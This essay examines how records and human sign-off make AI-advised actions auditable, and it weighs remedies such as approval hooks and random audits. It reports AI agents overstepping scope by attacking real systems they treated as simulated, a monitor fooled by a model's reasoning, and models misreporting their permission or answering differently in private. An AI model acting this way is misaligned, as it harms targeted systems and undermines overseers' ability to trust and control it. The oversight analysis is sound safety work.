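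People invent reasons too, as the experiments with swapped photographs showed. Those results don't show whether people or models are more reliable, because the photograph test measured whether people would defend a choice they hadn't made, while the hint tests measure how often a model leaves out an influence. A model writes its reasoning before it acts, so the reasoning can't be an excuse made up after somebody complained. Researchers can also change one fact and run the model again. A person, however, may know something that isn't in any file, such as their own unease about an applicant's business, and can tell an investigator about it.

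### Who reads the log?

METR's transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged only two million, the whole set would contain about 2 billion words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 68 working years to read it all, slightly longer than for Haldane's CDO-squared.

The researchers had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The agents doing the reading also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the reading.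 METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

Anthropic had the same problem on a larger scale. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents, but that search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken one person 77 working years. Anthropic found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

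More material can even make the reader less accurate. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which uses another Claude model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, results and instructions, it flagged about 50 percent.

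Lotz and Wenzel write that records of agents' reasoning are usually too long for people to review. That is true of large research tasks, but an agent that repairs one sales report might take a dozen steps, which an auditor could read in a few minutes. An auditor who already suspects a problem with the salaries table can also easily search a long log for the table's name and ignore the rest, so having an AI read the log matters most when nobody knows what to look for.

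### What does a person add?

A lawyer asking about a command a year later can question the same engineer who ran it, though the engineer's memory may have faded. Anthropic questioned Claude by cutting off a transcript at a chosen point, adding a question and generating an answer. This method avoids fading memory, but an investigator can generate as many answers as time allows. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to attack a real company's website, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When they asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

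People also change their stories under questioning, and many are franker in private. But a witness has to give one account under oath and can go to prison for lying. In the humanities grants case, the signed notices concealed who had made the decisions, and sworn testimony helped establish who it was. An engineer also has a job and a reputation to lose. The company behind an AI agent has something to lose as well, and courts can question its staff, but they may never have seen the step in dispute.

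A person at the last step can also refuse, and so can an agent if the system lets it. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times and then kept going until it ran out of budget.

The timing of an interruption seems to matter. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of runs when researchers gave it immediately before a harmful action, but in 40 percent when they gave it three turns earlier. When a person carries out an AI's decisions, there is an interruption right before every action, which is when the reminder worked better. But the interruption does little good if the person spends 1.2 seconds on it, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did.

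Adding a person can also make the record worse. When an engineer gets advice from a private chatbot, the company has no record of that advice, which an agent's log could have included.

### Logging the AI and keeping the person

A company could try to get both by logging everything the AI system does and still requiring a person to execute the result. The engineer would ask for help through a company tool that saved the question, the model's version, its reasoning and its answer, then run the command under their own login. If the answer had offered the one-table command first and the schema-wide command second, the auditor could see that the engineer had read both and run the broader one, and could ask why. The auditor couldn't learn this from the database log alone, which would leave out the alternative, or from an agent's log, which would include no human choice.

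This arrangement would have helped at Meta, where the advice happened to be on a forum that investigators could read. But it keeps weaknesses from both sides. The engineer can still invent a reason, and the saved answer gives them a good one to copy, as Jill copied the tool's explanation. The model's reasoning may omit what shaped its advice. The engineer will probably read the answer and skip the reasoning, where the influence is more likely to appear. People can still use a private chatbot, and once the company's log looks complete, an auditor has less reason to suspect that they did.

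Having a person approve every action is also slow. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in its incident, and approving them at one minute each would have taken 31 hours. A company would therefore probably require approval only for the steps it expected to matter. For the other steps, the auditor would have the agent's log, but no person would have chosen them.

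## What can make AI-advised actions legible again?

A company that asks people to approve only the important steps can also change how those steps reach them and what the approvers write down. Each remedy below restores part of the information an outsider needs.

| Remedy | What it mainly restores | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes and separable parts | What happened | Dividing the work | Reviewers prefer small changes and seem to read them better |
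| Links to sources | What happened | Keeping the audio or documents | People rarely follow links unless checking is quick |
| Machine checking | What happened | Writing the specification | Very strong for whatever the specification covers |
| Tests of understanding | What, and some of why | Authors' and reviewers' time | Too early to say |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Why | People also ignore some good advice | Several experiments |
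| Written reasons | Why | Perhaps a minute per decision | Fewer bad acceptances, but often vague reasons |
| Enforced approval points | Who acted | Delay and hurried approvals | Developers want them |
| Random audits | Who and why | Hours per case | Field experiments on corruption |
| Monitoring pooled records | The combined effect | Access to everyone's records | Good when there are enough cases |

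### Smaller pieces

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches with 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. If the phone rings before he finishes, the watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger piece, and joins ten larger pieces into a watch. If the phone rings, he loses only the piece he is working on.

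Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 percent at every step. Tempus has to get through 1,000 steps in a row, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to get through ten at a time, and he succeeds about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). Counting the work they lose, Hora needs about 1,170 steps on average to finish a watch and Tempus about 2.3 million. (Haldane, who retold the story in his speech on financial networks, wrote that Hora completes nine watches in ten attempts, but that is the rate for a single sub-assembly.)

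A reviewer of a 10,000-line change has to remember the beginning while reading the end, and may have to start again after a meeting. Jason Cohen found that reviewers at Cisco reported fewer defects per line in larger changes, and he advised reviewing no more than about 400 lines at a time. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 51 percent of reviewers said they were more likely to postpone or skip a very large AI-written pull request if nobody had divided it up. Some respondents wanted contributors to send such work in stages or wanted a limit on how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open.

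Dividing a change helps much less if the pieces affect one another. Reviewers of GitHub's 128 pull requests had to consider 8,128 pairs of changes. If the changes had fallen into 16 separate parts of the program, eight in each, and the parts could affect each other only through a few agreed connections, reviewers would have had to consider 448 pairs of changes within the parts and 120 pairs of parts. Haldane compared the mortgage securities of the 2000s to the opposite design, in which somebody assembles parts taken at random, one from each of 1,000 watches.

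Small pieces also make drift easier, as with the lending guideline that rose by one percentage point a quarter. Comparing the current version with one from three years ago would reveal the drift and take little more time than comparing it with last quarter's.

### Links from a draft to its sources

Some AI scribes link each sentence of a draft note to the part of the conversation it is based on. Dr. Cole could click on "Patient reports chest pain when climbing stairs" and hear herself ask the question and Paul answer "uh-uh". She could check the sentence in a few seconds without relying on her memory.

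Checking every sentence would still take her about five minutes for a 1,000-word note, assuming 60 sentences at five seconds each, or an hour and 40 minutes for twenty patients. Checking only the ten sentences about drugs, doses and diagnoses would take under a minute per note, but it might have missed the chest pain, which is a symptom.

The clearest measurement of whether people use source links comes from web search. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked on one of its sources in only 1 percent of visits. Most of those people had little at stake, while a doctor signing a medical record has more. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people, who relied on wrong AI answers less when an explanation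 made checking much easier than doing the task themselves. A link to a four-second audio clip should therefore help more than a link to a 40-page report.

The links can also be wrong. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines in 2023 and found that only 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Current systems may do better, but a reader who sees a link and doesn't open it may trust the sentence too much. Links don't help with omissions, because a sentence missing from the draft has no link. They also stop working when the clinic deletes the audio, so they help the doctor who signs the note much more than the investigator who reads it eight months later.

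### A short specification and a program that checks it

Some artifacts are too long for anyone to read, but a person can state in a few lines what such an artifact must do. If this statement, called a specification, is precise enough, a program can check whether the artifact meets it.

The engineer could write a one-line specification saying that `reporting` can read the invoices table and no other table. A script that compared the account's permissions with that line would have caught the schema-wide command immediately. Without the words "and no other table", the same command would have passed the check.

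Mathematics has the strictest version of this. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, they state that the square root of 2 is irrational by writing that no fraction multiplied by itself equals 2. A reader who understands the statement and trusts the checker knows what even a very long proof establishes.

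In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is extremely hard to get even slightly better approximate answers than current methods give. The proof-checking program Lean has checked the proof. But Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that people seemed to have understood almost none of the 372 results. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, told him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. When she asked an AI model what one component of the proof was supposed to achieve, it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

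In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a Lean-checked result is still basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. The check is an unusually good authority because anyone can rerun it, but it doesn't give him the understanding he would need to adapt the proof to another problem. The release also contains little information about who did the work or how. The papers name only OpenAI as the author, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used.

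A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Small differences are easy to miss. In Lean, for example, 1 divided by 0 equals 0, and so does 2 minus 3 in the natural numbers. Still, comparing two statements takes far less time than checking a long proof line by line.

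Specifications for software tend to be longer. Researchers in Australia verified seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009. The code had about 8,700 lines, the main specification about 4,900 and the proof about 200,000. The proof took about 20 person-years. AI can now do much of the proving, so writing and checking the specification may become the most laborious part.

There is strong evidence that verification works. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that they had found more than 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding the compilers random programs. One of the compilers, CompCert, was partly verified, and the wrong-code bugs they found in it came from its unverified parts. But verification requires a specification, and nobody knows how to specify what makes a flood plan wise or a loan refusal fair.

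### Can the author explain the work?

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to test directly whether authors understand their papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, STOC therefore limits each author to five submissions and publishes every submission with its authors' names. At least one author must also present the paper to the reviewers in a 20- to 30-minute video. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the presenter to be a visible human author, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

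In November STOC listed 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules, so nobody can tell how much the limit helped. ICLR, a much larger machine learning conference, allows each author 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major AI conference.

A good talk shows that the speaker can explain the main ideas and why they matter, but not that the speaker came up with them. Because the videos were due two weeks after the papers, an author could have submitted first and learned the proof afterwards. That is acceptable for a conference, which mainly needs speakers who can answer questions in June. Learning afterwards would be too late for the engineer, who needs to understand the command before running it.

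The video could easily become a formality. Reviewers don't have to watch it, although they can reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is feasible, but if members watch only the videos of papers they already suspect, most authors will learn that the talk hardly matters.

An author could also read an AI-written script aloud. The blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026) suggests that this would be easy to notice, and raises the concern that judging papers by the video will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers. A well-rehearsed script would be harder to notice, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask a question.

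This also takes authors' time. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished talk. STOC 2027 doesn't require polish, but even half a day for each of the 1,665 papers comes to more than 800 working days.

Live questions are harder to prepare for. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) recommends a statement on hiring from a group of theory faculty. They want departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test the candidate's understanding of them, for example through a blackboard talk. An interviewer can drop one of a theorem's assumptions and ask which step of the proof fails. A department can do that for five candidates, but a conference would struggle to do it for 1,665 papers.

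Of the software project reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 55.6 percent said that when they suspect a newcomer has submitted an AI-written change without much thought, they ask for evidence that the newcomer understands it before they review it. The reviewers also rated a professional response to early feedback as one of the most convincing signs of a serious contributor, although a chatbot can now write such a response.

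STOC calls its rules experiments. Its *Call for Papers* lists 1 February 2027 as the date when authors will learn which papers have been accepted, but the talks in June will be a better test of whether the rules worked.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If Neil had to enter a decision before the bank's tool showed its recommendation, the file would contain both. An auditor could then see which refusals Neil decided on his own and which he made only after reading the advice.

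In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. So the procedure made their judgments more independent without clearly making them better. Recording their findings first didn't take them any longer, perhaps because they had to study the X-ray anyway.

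Zana Buçinca and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In an experiment with 199 people, they compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A bank that requires its officers to decide first should therefore expect them to look for ways around the rule. Neil could enter "refuse" for every applicant in two seconds and then change his answer to match the tool. The bank could detect this by checking how long he spent on his first decisions, or whether they were any more accurate than guesses.

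The engineer asked the AI because they didn't know the database command, but they could have first written down what the report needed, which was to read the invoices table. That sentence takes ten seconds to write, records the engineer's own reason, and can serve as the specification for checking the AI's command.

Organizations can also ask for a written reason after the advice is given. Many forms ask for one only when someone rejects a recommendation. If writing the reason takes a minute and accepting takes one click, an officer with a long queue has a strong incentive to accept. Asking for a reason either way removes that incentive, and in the experiment with 129 students it reduced how often people accepted flawed suggestions. It would also take an officer with 60 files a day an hour. Organizations could reduce that to six minutes by asking about a random tenth of the files, and telling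 the officer which ones only after the decision.

The form could have the officer name the fact that would have changed the decision, since asking for more text won't fix reasons like "worth adding". An answer such as "I would have approved at debt payments below 45 percent" is short, and an auditor can compare it with what the officer did in other cases.

### Approval points that people can't skip

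In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) asked 860 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI's help, and turned the answers into 35 guidelines. A year later, in August and September 2026, they asked 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer whether they wanted to adopt the guidelines.

| What developers should demand of AI | Wanted to adopt it |
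|---|---|
| Explanations with links to their sources | 98 percent |
| Small changes, with human sign-off for consequential ones | 94 percent |
| A readable list of differences before it changes infrastructure | 94 percent |
| Artifacts traceable to a reviewed design | 94 percent |
| Labels on AI-generated contributions | 81 percent |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure. Endorsing a good practice in a survey also takes no effort. Only about 8 percent of the Microsoft developers invited in 2026 responded. The figures show what developers want, not whether they would click on the links or read the lists.

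One developer asked for human approval "enforced by actual governance tools (hooks, vs prompts)". A developer can prompt an AI agent to get approval before changing permissions, but the agent may not comply. A hook is code that runs automatically at a set point and can block the action. For example, the database could block any command that opens more than one table until a named engineer approves it. The approval should come from a device the agent can't use, so that the agent can't approve its own command.

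A hook like this gives very good evidence of who approved the command, and of what they approved if it displays the list of tables first, but almost no evidence of why they approved it. It works best when it rarely interrupts people, because an engineer who gets fifty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

Linking each change to an approved design supplies part of the missing reason. If the design states that `reporting` produces sales figures from invoices, an auditor who follows the link will see that the design doesn't require salaries. But an AI system can fill in the link as easily as it writes a commit message, and a link doesn't show that the change follows from the design. Somebody has to open a few of the links and compare the changes with the designs.

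### Random audits and pooled records

A random audit tests whether the record is useful. The auditor picks an action from the past week, tries to work out from the record alone who did it, what it changed and why, and then checks those answers with the person who did it. A week is short enough that the person still remembers the action and the clinic or company still has the audio or chat.

The number of cases an auditor needs to check depends on how common the problem is, and hardly at all on how many decisions the signer made. Suppose a signer can't explain 5 percent of their decisions. A random sample of 20 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance. If each case takes an hour, checking 60 takes 60 hours whether the signer made 1,000 decisions that month or about 60,000, as one of Cigna's doctors did. Random sampling is much worse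 at finding a single disastrous mistake, so auditors should also check the riskiest actions.

The best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from research on corruption. Benjamin Olken (2007) studied more than 600 road-building projects in Indonesian villages. Telling villages in advance that they would be audited, when the usual chance was about 4 percent, reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. But officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which auditors were less likely to punish. People who expect an audit of their company's AI tool may switch to a chatbot on their own phone.

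People are more likely to hide their use of AI if auditors treat it as the offence. Ye describes how ICML, a machine learning conference, used hidden prompts to find reviewers who had used AI under rules that banned it, then rejected hundreds of submissions. Ye also cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. Auditors will probably learn more about AI's role if they ask people to explain the decision and don't penalize them for having had help.

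Somebody has to count outcomes across the whole organization to see the combined effect of many actions, because audits of single actions can't reveal it. This works for a bank with thousands of similar loans but not for a company that makes three big decisions a year. Haldane compared examining banks one at a time to judging an electricity grid from data on its power stations but not its power lines. He suggested also sampling the connections between banks, or starting from one firm and following its links outwards.

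An auditor can do the same with software by picking pairs of changes that affect the same data, or by starting from one account and following every permission it has. Starting from `reporting`, they would find all forty engineers' grants at once. A script could produce that list every month in a few minutes, but the company would have to assign someone to read it.
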